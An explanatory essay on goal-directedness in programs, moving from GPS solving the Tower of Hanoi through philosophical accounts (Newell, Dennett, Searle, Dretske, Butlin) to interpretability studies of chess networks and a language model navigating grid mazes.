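The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the left peg to the right one, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements, because each disc can be on any peg and the rules fix the order of the discs on a peg. Newell and Simon called such a set of arrangements and the moves between them a problem space. *Problem Solving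 and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) explains the concept with the same puzzle.

The table shows a simplified version of how GPS finds it. A difference is a disc on the wrong peg, and the program deals with the largest such disc first.

| What the program finds | Subgoal it creates | Move it makes | Subgoal it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disc is not on the right peg | Large to right | None yet | |
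| Medium disc is on top of the large one | Medium to middle | None yet | |
| Small disc is on top of the medium one | Small to right | 1. Small to right | Small to right |
| Medium disc is free | | 2. Medium to middle | Medium to middle |
| Small disc is where the large one must go | Small to middle | 3. Small to middle | Small to middle |
| Large disc is free | | 4. Large to right | Large to right |
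| Medium disc is not on the right peg | Medium to right | None yet | |
| Small disc is on top of the medium one | Small to left | 5. Small to left | Small to left |
| Medium disc is free | | 6. Medium to right | Medium to right |
| Small disc is not on the right peg | Small to right | 7. Small to right | Small to right |

The user entered one goal, and the program created seven more. Nobody told it to put the small disc back on the left peg at move 5. That move is instrumental because the program makes it only to free the medium disc.

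Subgoals also let the program get past a trap much like the dead ends in Lehman and Stanley's mazes. The number of discs on the right peg after each move is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. A search that used this count as its score and rejected any move that lowered it would never make move 3.

But a person supplied the instruction to start with the largest disc, and much of the program's skill depends on it. If the simplified version started with the smallest disc instead, it would keep putting that disc on the right peg and then having to take it off, though it would still solve the puzzle in twelve moves.

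### The British Museum algorithm

A program could instead list every legal sequence of moves, shortest first, and check whether each one ends with all the discs on the right. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this kind of procedure the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys with typewriters would eventually reproduce all the books in the British Museum. They were describing a program that generated every possible proof in logic until it found the required one. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, used rules of thumb to avoid such an exhaustive search.

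For three discs, none of the 576 legal sequences of one to six moves solves the puzzle, and only one of the 1,086 sequences of seven moves does. The listing program therefore has to reject at least 576 sequences, and possibly more than 1,600, whereas GPS never makes a wrong move.

Only part of that saving is due to the goal. The listing program wastes most of its effort returning to arrangements it has already reached. A program that marked each arrangement when it first reached it, as the maze program does with squares, would mark only 19 before it got to those seven moves away. Memory alone works less well on larger puzzles. With ten discs, the best solution takes 1,023 moves, but the marking program would go through 58,025 arrangements before it reached the last step.

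Changing the target from the right peg to the middle one shows the goal's contribution more clearly. The listing program still produces the same sequences in the same order and only stops at a different one. GPS, however, now starts by moving the small disc to the middle peg instead of the right peg. Only the stored goal has changed, so it must be a cause of the first move.

The strongest claim that GPS supports is that a goal can be a cause inside a mechanism. The description of the finished stack is in the computer's memory before the first move. Newell and colleagues held that a program of simple information processes explains behaviour if it generates that behaviour. In GPS, some of those processes create and remove goals and compare states with them. Tracing the voltages in the circuits could also explain the behaviour without mentioning a purpose, but that explanation would be different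 for every make of computer. The goal helps to explain why they all make the same first move.

People's goals may work differently. GPS keeps its unfinished subgoals in order and never loses one. Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that people have no such special store for goals. In their model, a goal is an ordinary memory, which takes time to strengthen, competes with memories of old goals and may need a cue to bring it back. They tested the model against the times and errors of people doing the Tower of Hanoi. If they are right, a person can forget why she moved the small disc. Her goals would still cause her moves, but less reliably than the program's goals cause its moves.

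### McDermott's warning

A programmer can easily make a program look as if it has goals by naming part of it GOAL. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against this in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Paine (2009) explains that McDermott thought sloppy thinking was damaging the field's credibility. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, McDermott complains about researchers who give programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He says that a researcher who does this is, "until proven innocent", assuming what he ought to show, and that he should instead use a name like "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone of what the program does.

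McDermott included GPS among his examples. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better.

His test is easy to apply to GPS. If a programmer renames the goal structure to G0034, the program makes the same seven moves, so the name doesn't affect them. Changing the structure's contents from the right peg to the middle one does change the first move. In another program, a structure called GOAL might only appear on the screen, and changing its contents would not affect what the program did.

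The structure's role in selecting actions would therefore answer McDermott. Newell (1980) takes this view of knowledge in general in *The Knowledge Level*. He writes that when AI researchers explain an action by saying that a program knows something, they mean that some structure in the program holds that knowledge and was involved in the right way in selecting the action.

A thermostat's dial would pass this test too, because turning it changes when the heating comes on. We could accept that the thermostat has a very simple represented goal, or require more, such as the ability to create subgoals, which GPS has. Either way, passing the test shows only that the structure guides action. McDermott's warning still applies to anything else the word "goal" suggests, such as that the program would be disappointed if it failed.

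### Predicting from goals and knowledge

Engineers can describe a computer as a circuit with voltages, as logic that handles ones and zeros, or as a program that handles symbols. Someone working at one level rarely needs to know much about the levels below. Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level. At this level a system, or agent, has only goals, knowledge, and a body with which it can act. Its behaviour follows one law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

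People use this principle all the time. One of Newell's examples is "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars." The speaker doesn't know how the man's brain works but can still predict that the car will be fixed.

An observer who knows the rules of the Tower of Hanoi and the program's goal can likewise predict that GPS will get all the discs onto the right peg. But the observer can't predict whether it will take seven moves or twelve, because Newell's principle of rationality doesn't require an agent to choose the best action, and he treats all actions that lead to the goal as equally acceptable. The version that starts with the largest disc and the version that starts with the smallest have different programs but the same goal and the same knowledge of the rules. Attributing a second goal of saving effort to the faster version would give the right prediction, but neither version contains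 such a goal.

Newell accepted that the knowledge level is incomplete. He assumed that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which would mean that anyone who had learned the rules of chess could play it perfectly. This assumption works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but to predict whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, we have to consider how they store and process information.

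Knowing everything about an agent's knowledge and goals isn't always enough to predict what it will do. Newell takes an example from Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess's lover must open one of two doors, behind which are a tiger that will kill him and a beautiful rival of hers whom he will have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him, and he opens the door she has chosen, but the story ends without revealing what comes out. Her goals conflict, and Newell sees no reason why a higher principle should settle the conflict.

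Knowledge described at the knowledge level need not have its own place in the program's memory. A good chess player could work out endless facts about a position, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, and whether it still could if a bishop moved. No machine could store them all, so it stores the position and works out what it needs. Similarly, GPS has the rules from the start, but the need to move the small disc to the left peg isn't written anywhere in its memory until the program works it out. Newell also describes a goal, at the level of the program, as data structures together with the processes that use them.

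Newell thought the knowledge level was a real feature of some systems, whereas Dennett leaves this more to the observer. Newell pointed out that not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, so whether one can be depends on the circuit. But he defined knowledge as whatever can be ascribed to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields its behaviour, which seems to give the observer a role. The two ideas are compatible if observers may try any description they like and the system determines which ones predict well.

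*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) later used the idea to define general intelligence. Under this definition, a system is generally intelligent if it comes close to an ideal knowledge-level system across a broad enough range of goals and knowledge. A system needs goals to meet this standard, but it doesn't matter where they come from.

### Who sets the problem

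A critic can accept all of this and still say that the problem belongs to the programmer. The philosopher John Haugeland put this bluntly when he said that computers don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he was discussing language, and that his reason was that a computer has no sense of self, and so no sense that events could enlarge or diminish it. On his view, it therefore can't understand a story that depends on someone's shame or embarrassment.

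GPS certainly has nothing at stake in the Tower of Hanoi, since it is no worse off if the puzzle goes unsolved. But Haugeland asks for a sense of self and a capacity for embarrassment as well as an end that matters to the system. A hungry slime mould has such an end but presumably lacks the other two.

John Searle's objection also concerns what the program's goal is about. He thought that the functions of things depend on observers. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone is watching, but in his view we say the heart is *for* pumping blood only because we value survival. He thought computation depends on observers too, since physics alone doesn't make a pattern of voltages into a symbol. On this view, GPS has a goal about discs only because people interpret its symbols as discs.

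The Tower of Hanoi is a good example for Searle. Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, mentions that biologists turned the puzzle into a maze with the same structure, in which paths corresponded to moves, and that ants can apparently learn to solve it. GPS's symbols would fit the ants' maze as well as a stack of discs, and nothing inside the program determines which of the two it is working on.

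Searle seems right about GPS on this point, and Newell admits that the knowledge level assumes that symbols are about things without explaining how they can be. But this doesn't mean that the goal's effect depends on an observer. Changing the target changes the first move even if nobody is looking, and whether the symbols stand for discs or for paths. One could try to settle what they stand for by connecting the program to a camera and a robot arm. Searle considered a similar suggestion in 1980 and replied that the camera would just supply more symbols. Others, such as the philosopher Fred Dretske, have tried to explain the connection between symbols and things through a system's own learning.

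Cox's own criticism is more practical. AI researchers usually represent a problem as a starting state, a goal and a model of what each action does, which he says leaves out what is wrong with the starting state and why the goal is worth reaching. Suppose a program has to put block A on block B. It can make a plan and change it if someone moves the blocks, but its only justification is that a person gave it the goal. Now suppose the blocks are the walls of a house, and the program has to put a triangular block on top as a roof to keep the rain out. If it stores only "triangle on top", it still has no other justification. Cox wants the program to also represent that the furniture gets wet because the roof is missing.

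If someone built a glass dome over the whole house, a program that represented the reason for the roof could drop the goal of building it, while a program that stored only the goal would finish the roof anyway. As in the devaluation test, the outcome has lost its value, and only a system that tracks that value can respond to the loss.

But the reason is another goal. The roof is meant to keep the rain out so that the furniture stays dry and keeps its value to the owner. A programmer could enter each of these steps, and Haugeland could still make the same remark. Cox's proposal makes the program's goals more flexible, and he also wants programs to detect problems on their own, but this doesn't by itself make anything matter to the program.

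Cox then distinguishes problems from puzzles. In his view, something is a problem for an agent only if it threatens to limit the agent's choice of goals or actions. If so, the Tower of Hanoi is not a problem for people either, unless something depends on solving it. That is hard to accept, since psychologists have used this puzzle to study human problem solving for decades. It seems better to say that people can solve problems that don't threaten them, and that a program can have a goal without having a reason for it.

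### The teacher's problem

Suppose a teacher gives a pupil a three-disc Tower of Hanoi and asks her to move the stack to the right. The pupil didn't choose the puzzle, and she may care only about finishing, not about where the discs end up. But if she works out the seven moves, we say that she solved it, not the teacher. So showing that someone else set GPS's problem isn't enough to show that GPS didn't solve it.

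The comparison works well for explaining individual moves. The pupil put the small disc back on the left peg because it was in the way of the medium one, and the same explanation holds for GPS. Her reason for doing the puzzle at all is hardly relevant, since a child who loves puzzles may make exactly the same moves as one whose parents have promised her ice cream.

It works less well for explaining how the goal was adopted. The pupil understood a request and agreed to it, and she could have refused. She could also have cheated by lifting all three discs at once while the teacher was looking away. If the teacher announces that lunch is early, she may leave the discs where they are. GPS does not accept a goal in any comparable sense, because its having a goal consists only of someone having entered one into the program. It also continues when there is no longer a reason to finish, unless someone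 stops it.

The pupil may also have done more of the work. The teacher told her the rules and the target, but probably didn't tell her to think about the largest disc first. Newell gives a more dramatic example of how much such help can matter. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes, each covering two squares. Working through the possible layouts would take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so the task is impossible. When Newell wrote, nobody had found a reasonable way to get a program to look for a better representation, such as counting colours, so a person who supplied it would have done most of the solving.

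This is a better reason to give the programmer some of the credit than the fact that GPS doesn't care. How much credit the programmer deserves depends on what they supplied, so it can differ between programs even if none of them cares about anything.

A critic could reply that the solving is the pupil's because she cares about something, even if only lunch. Her caring explains why she agreed to do the puzzle and why we can praise her for sticking with it. But it is hard to see why wanting lunch should make seven disc moves a solution if they would not otherwise be one.

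## Chess programs and the use of attributing goals

A programmer can find GPS's goal in its memory and change it. Strong chess programs differ in whether they contain a comparable goal, but people who play against them nearly always assume that they are trying to win. In a 1971 article, Dennett used the example of playing against a chess program to distinguish three ways of predicting behavior, which he called the physical, design and intentional stances.

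### Two checks with a knight

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, describe a game that shows how the stances differ. Their program, playing White against a person, could give check by moving a knight to h6, which would force checkmate in three moves. It moved the knight to d6 instead, which also gave check but would force checkmate in five.

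Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. If you knew the charge in every memory cell, you could in principle work out that the knight would go to d6, but this would take far longer than any game. The physical stance is mainly useful when something breaks. *Intentional systems* (2023), a blog post on Dennett's article, gives the example of wet matches. A match is designed to light when someone strikes it, so to explain why a wet one doesn't, we have to mention the water. Similarly, if the chess computer's processor overheats, we can't predict what it does next from its program or from the goal of winning.

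Someone who takes the design stance assumes the machine works as its makers intended. This program uses a neural network to estimate White's chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest estimate. The network sorts these chances into 128 equal bands, the highest starting at about 99.2 per cent. In its training data, any move that forced checkmate counted as 100 per cent, however long the checkmate took. An observer who knows this can predict that the program will hardly distinguish between h6 and d6. But the observer has to run the network to find out which one it will play, and even this small version has 9 million adjustable numbers.

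An observer taking the intentional stance predicts the move that a player who wants to win and understands the position should make. This requires only some knowledge of chess, and it works on programs the observer has never seen. Here the observer correctly predicts that the program will play a winning move, although a typical position has about 30 legal moves. An observer who assumed that the program also wanted to win quickly would have wrongly predicted h6.

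Predictions about the following moves are less safe. A person who starts a five-move checkmate usually finishes it. This program has no record of its earlier moves, so on its next turn it may begin a different winning plan, and then another. Ruoss and colleagues warn that it can draw or even lose a won game this way. They call the program indecisive, which describes its behavior, but only the design stance explains why this happens when it is far ahead and not when the game is close. To prevent this, they let Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, choose the move whenever the program's five best options all looked almost certain to win.

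### The centre of gravity and the lost socks

According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett asks whether we can predict a program by treating it as though it had purposes, not whether it "really" has them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he denies that this makes goals exist only in the observer's mind, comparing beliefs and goals to centres of gravity. We can't find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but we need it to work out when the chair will tip over. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but useless.

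He also proposes that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. Someone recording a thousand games by a chess program could write down every move, or could write "it plays the strongest move" and list the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, the pattern is real, even if nobody has noticed it. Observers still have to choose which patterns to look for, but choosing a bad description doesn't make it shorter.

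The usual objection is that a description can be useful without explaining what causes the moves. In one of Dennett's own examples, a programmer complained to him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program contained that rule or anything like it. The habit resulted from how its parts worked together.

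Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* compares three characters. Mary is a person, Ruth is a copy of Mary's design, and Sally behaves just like Mary but has a different design. We can predict all three equally well by attributing the same beliefs and goals to them, so accurate predictions can't show that Sally works the way Mary does. A chess program can play the last stage of a game perfectly by looking up each possible position in a table of known results. Its opponent would do very well to assume that it was trying to win, even though the program doesn't work anything out.

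Dennett accepts that a pattern in behaviour doesn't imply a matching pattern in the brain, and he thinks this is as true of people as of computers. So the objection doesn't refute him, but it limits what we can conclude from a successful prediction. To find out whether something like a goal causes a program's moves, we have to look inside the program or interfere with it.

### Three programs that play well

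Stockfish plays by searching ahead. Suppose it is comparing two moves. The opponent has two replies to the first, which would leave Stockfish with a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of winning. Stockfish scores the first move 40, because a good opponent will choose the reply that is worse for Stockfish. It then finds a reply to the second move that would leave it with only a 30 per cent chance. It can stop there, because the second move is already worse than the first and further replies could only lower its score. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning.

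Since Stockfish can't follow every line to the end of the game, it also needs a way to score unfinished positions. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), it uses rules that people wrote, recently supplemented by a neural network. Like GPS, Stockfish contains a description of success, in this case checkmate, and uses it to choose what to do.

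AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how this works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same method. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search explores those moves, returning most often to the ones that turn out well, and the program plays the move the search visited most. After the game, training adjusts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search visited and its estimates towards the actual result. The network gradually learns to predict what a search would find, which improves later searches.

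Ruoss and colleagues' program learned without playing. They took positions from 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second to evaluate each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. During a game, the transformer rates each legal move once, and the program plays the best-rated one without searching through the moves that could follow.

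In 2024, researchers compared three approaches to computer chess in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. A higher rating means better results against the other programs.

| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |
| Leela, limited search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, limited search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
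| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's suggested moves alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero's suggested moves alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |

The transformer was rated more than 600 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it would win only a few per cent of the available points against it. But in fast games against people on Lichess, it earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since fewer than 2 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues add that comparisons between such different programs need care. Leela and AlphaZero, for instance, receive the history of the game, while the transformer receives little more than the current position.

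An opponent could take the intentional stance towards every program in the table. Only those in the top half run a search that someone wrote, so if the others look ahead, they must do so inside the network.

### Looking ahead inside a network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on a version of Leela's network, without its search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one could not.

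In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn is forced to take it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chose the knight move only because it looked like a typical good sacrifice, the numbers it computed for h4 shouldn't matter much. To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly changed the position in a way that affected which move was best. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. They repeated this for different squares and layers.

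When they replaced the numbers for the square of White's second move (h4 in this puzzle), the network became much less likely to choose the right first move. Doing this in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from h4, the square of White's first move and the square they had altered, the most influential square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

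They also found a component in a later layer that often carries information from the square of White's later move to the square of White's first move. Cutting this single connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to predict from the network's numbers where White's later move would land. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they gave it numbers from an untrained copy.

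The replacement and cutting experiments are the more important evidence, because a network could contain information about a later move without using it. Together they show that something representing the later move helps the network select the present one. This is close to a represented goal, though one like GPS's subgoals, since the rook move matters only as a way to win. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed likely to require looking ahead, so their results can't show how often the network does this in ordinary games. The researchers also did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

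Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this using positions with two about equally good plans. Interfering with a later square in one plan often made the network more likely to start the other. He also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves. Cruz says he can't determine whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less than it seems for explaining the network's move, because in either case a representation of a later move is one of the causes.

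A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer produced the right move but the final layer did not. The tests for looking ahead still gave much the same results in these puzzles. Most of them required a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Yet when the researchers used the same network to estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves, its estimate was higher for the correct move 97 per cent of the time.

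The researchers suspected that the later layers gave too much weight to safety. When they adjusted the network's numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had dropped, but failed some that it had previously solved. The training method wasn't the cause, because the search that Leela learns from would have put about 93 per cent of its visits on the right move.

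So "it prefers to play safe" describes these moves better than "it is trying to win". The adjustment also gives some reason to think that a preference for safety helps cause the moves, which we could not have learned from prediction alone.

Newer networks have similar lapses. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a later Leela network could checkmate immediately with its queen, but gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. A beginner who wanted to win and saw the checkmate would play it, and so would Leela with even a very short search.

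### Red pellets and pictures of pandas

Dretske thought that what matters is how an internal state came to control behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions for behaviour that thought governs:

1. A type of internal state is correlated with some feature of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
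3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a particular state when it sees a red pellet, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. It would not have learned this if the state had not been correlated with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

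A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, because an engineer made the connection between the cold and the heating. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design don't. The obvious reply is that if they did, thermostats would be agents, as would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, but Butlin admits that this reply is unsatisfying.

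Dretske (1993) concluded in *Can intelligence be artificial?* that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. As Butlin reports the argument, real intelligence has to come from learning, and nothing artificial can come from learning. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) replied that a state can be in a machine from the start and only later come to represent something. An engineer could therefore build in states that are bound to become representations once the machine is in use.

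The argument also seems to overlook machines that learn, which surprises Butlin, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks. Butlin thinks the real problem with Dretske's conditions is that they are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it on labelled pictures, adjusting it whenever its answer was wrong. It has internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these make it answer "panda" because training preserved the connections that gave right answers. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal. Butlin says it performs a function, as a heart does.

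Butlin therefore adds the requirement that learning be sensitive to what an output leads to later. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training takes no account of sequences. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, each action affects the next situation, so an action that brings no reward now can be worth taking because it leads to reward later. Butlin argues that reward-trained systems have goals because training selects their outputs for these later effects.

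### Credit for a quiet move

One way to train such a system is to have it store an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the system corrects this estimate using the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

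Imagine a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing before that. In some position it rates a quiet rook move at 0.2 and the capture of a pawn at 0.3. It tries the rook move anyway. The game isn't over, so R is 0. But after the opponent replies, the program finds itself in a position where its best move is rated 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the error is

0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52.

If the program corrects half of this error, its rating for the rook move rises from 0.2 to 0.46. The next time it reaches the position, it will rate the rook move above the pawn move. The rook move has still never produced a reward directly, and its rating rose only because of the position it led to. In later games the program can pass this credit back to the move before the rook move, and then to earlier moves.

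AlphaZero's training adjusts its estimates towards the final results of whole games instead of using this formula. Butlin accepts other methods as long as they also favour actions because of their consequences, so AlphaZero should qualify.

Butlin uses "goal" in an unusual sense, and says he is not trying to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. A program that only stores ratings has goals in this sense, although its moves are more like the habit of the rat that had pressed the lever 500 times. His goals are more like selected functions of a whole system, not just of one of its parts. Okasha similarly distinguishes what an animal wants from what its traits are for.

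### Where the transformer's moves come from

By Butlin's criterion, Ruoss and colleagues' transformer has no goal. It was trained much as AlexNet was, but to predict one of 128 bands of winning chances instead of one of 1,000 kinds of picture. It received positions in random order, and its answers didn't affect which position came next. For the quiet rook move, training would have moved its estimate closer to Stockfish's, say 72 per cent.

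Butlin imagines a system trained on correct answers to imitate a reward-trained agent. The imitator's actions lead to good results later, which helps to explain why they were in the training data. But its learning was not sensitive to those results, so he concludes that it isn't an agent. Leela's developers make a similar distinction for engineering reasons. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search method into a network, whereas Leela's developers were trying to make a network play as well as possible.

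The criterion gives stranger results in other cases. Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer isn't enough for agency, because it involves no learning. Stockfish would therefore probably not be an agent, although it looks ahead and chooses moves because they lead towards checkmate. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating searches by an earlier version of Leela, so by Butlin's standard it is an imitator too. Yet it represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues point out that imitation and self-play train a network in much the same way here, since both teach it to match the results of a search.

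If one network learned by self-play and another by imitation, and they happened to end up with the same weights, they would play the same moves in every position and respond the same way to every experiment. Butlin would say that only the self-play network has goals. He defends this by arguing that an account based only on what happens at the moment of action cannot easily distinguish AlexNet from a reward-trained game player, because neither does much reasoning before it acts.

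His argument convincingly explains where the moves came from. Only the self-play network makes its moves because similar moves led it to win. But this difference doesn't help predict what either network will do next, and both networks now produce their moves in the same way. So we should use a system's training history to determine what its outputs were selected for, and its present organisation to determine whether it represents a goal. Present behaviour is the evidence for that organisation, but ordinary games are weak evidence because many different mechanisms would produce the same good moves.

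A better test would be to change the rules so that the player who gives checkmate loses. A programmer could reverse the score that Stockfish assigns to checkmate, and it would then avoid giving checkmate in one move. Its scores for unfinished positions would still be wrong, but it would take the new rule into account wherever its search reached the end of the game. The transformer would still rate the same checkmate at close to 100 per cent. A programmer could make it play its lowest-rated move instead, but it would need new training data because its ratings would still assume that both players were trying to give checkmate afterwards.

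The transformer therefore serves its makers' purpose of winning at chess, and its ratings have the selected function of matching Stockfish's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead internally, since it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, but they did not test this. If it does look ahead, it probably has something like subgoals during play, even though its training never rewarded it for winning a game.

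## A language model crossing a grid

We can give a language model a goal in plain English, whereas we have to infer a chess network's goal from its training, its moves or its internal workings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to cross a grid to a marked square in as few steps as possible. They compared its moves with the best ones and then looked for signs of the goal in its internal activity.

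The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that anyone can download. It received each grid as text, with # for a wall, an underscore for an open square, A for its own position and G for the goal. It wrote some brief reasoning, then chose to move up, down, left or right. A program moved the A and showed the model the new grid.

The model could always see the whole grid. In earlier tests, Arghal and colleagues had hidden the distant squares, and the model ran into walls and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also kept doubling back. When a model wanders like this, it is hard to tell whether it can't find the goal or isn't pursuing it.

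### Right moves in turned mazes

The model tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floor to mazes with no loops. A standard search program called A* found the shortest paths. A move counted as right if it began a shortest path to G from the model's current position. The experimenters ended a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path.

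The model made the right move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent of the time on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor. In mazes without loops, where only one move in four is right, it made the right move 67 per cent of the time, far better than chance.

A model could score well without aiming for G. If it had a habit of moving right, for example, it would do well in mazes where G was on the right. Arghal and colleagues therefore reflected the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the positions of A and G. These changes don't affect how hard a maze is, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is evidence against a strong preference for a direction or corner, though the tests could have missed a slight one.

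### A key with no door

In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The model may have fetched the key as a means of reaching G, but the result is equally consistent with the model liking keys.

The experimenters then took away the door and left the key. The model still reached G in 99 per cent of runs, but in 17 per cent it picked up the key, which was now useless. It made few wrong moves, and three quarters of them took it towards the key. A third maze had two equally short paths to G, one with a key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

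The last figure is hard to interpret because, even without the key, the model might not have taken each path half the time. Arghal and colleagues ran the same maze without the key but don't report how often the model took each path. They do report that it reached G slightly less often with the key there, in 71.4 per cent of runs instead of 75.5. That difference of about four runs in a hundred could easily be chance.

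They suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. The instructions may also be partly responsible, because the prompt for these mazes explains what keys are for and stresses that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. Someone who read that might well take the key just in case. Leaving that instruction out when there was no door would help show which explanation is right.

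Either way, "it is trying to reach G" predicts most of what the model did, but not the detours. The mazes with doors could not have revealed this.

### Reading a map from the model

As the model processes text, each of its layers computes a large set of numbers. The researchers trained small separate programs, called probes, to predict facts about the maze from these numbers. One probe took the numbers from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was in that square. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

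The map was right for roughly 70 to 75 per cent of squares. It was vague about walls, and it tended to mark several squares near G as the goal. But even on the largest grids, the probe's best estimate of G's position was off by less than two steps on average. A simpler probe did much worse, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in an easily readable form.

A map like this could help explain errors that behaviour alone can't, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

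The reverse comparison weakens this. On the largest grids, 60 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, but 61 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. Over all the grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were right in the real maze and 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. If the model were acting on the decoded map, that map should have predicted its moves better than the real maze did. The agreement improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for A and G, but this also lets more moves count as right.

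Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the next five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row about once in a thousand tries, but that is a low standard because moves often repeat, as they do along a corridor. After the reasoning, the map was harder to read, but the probe got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time. By then, however, the model had usually stated its chosen move in writing.

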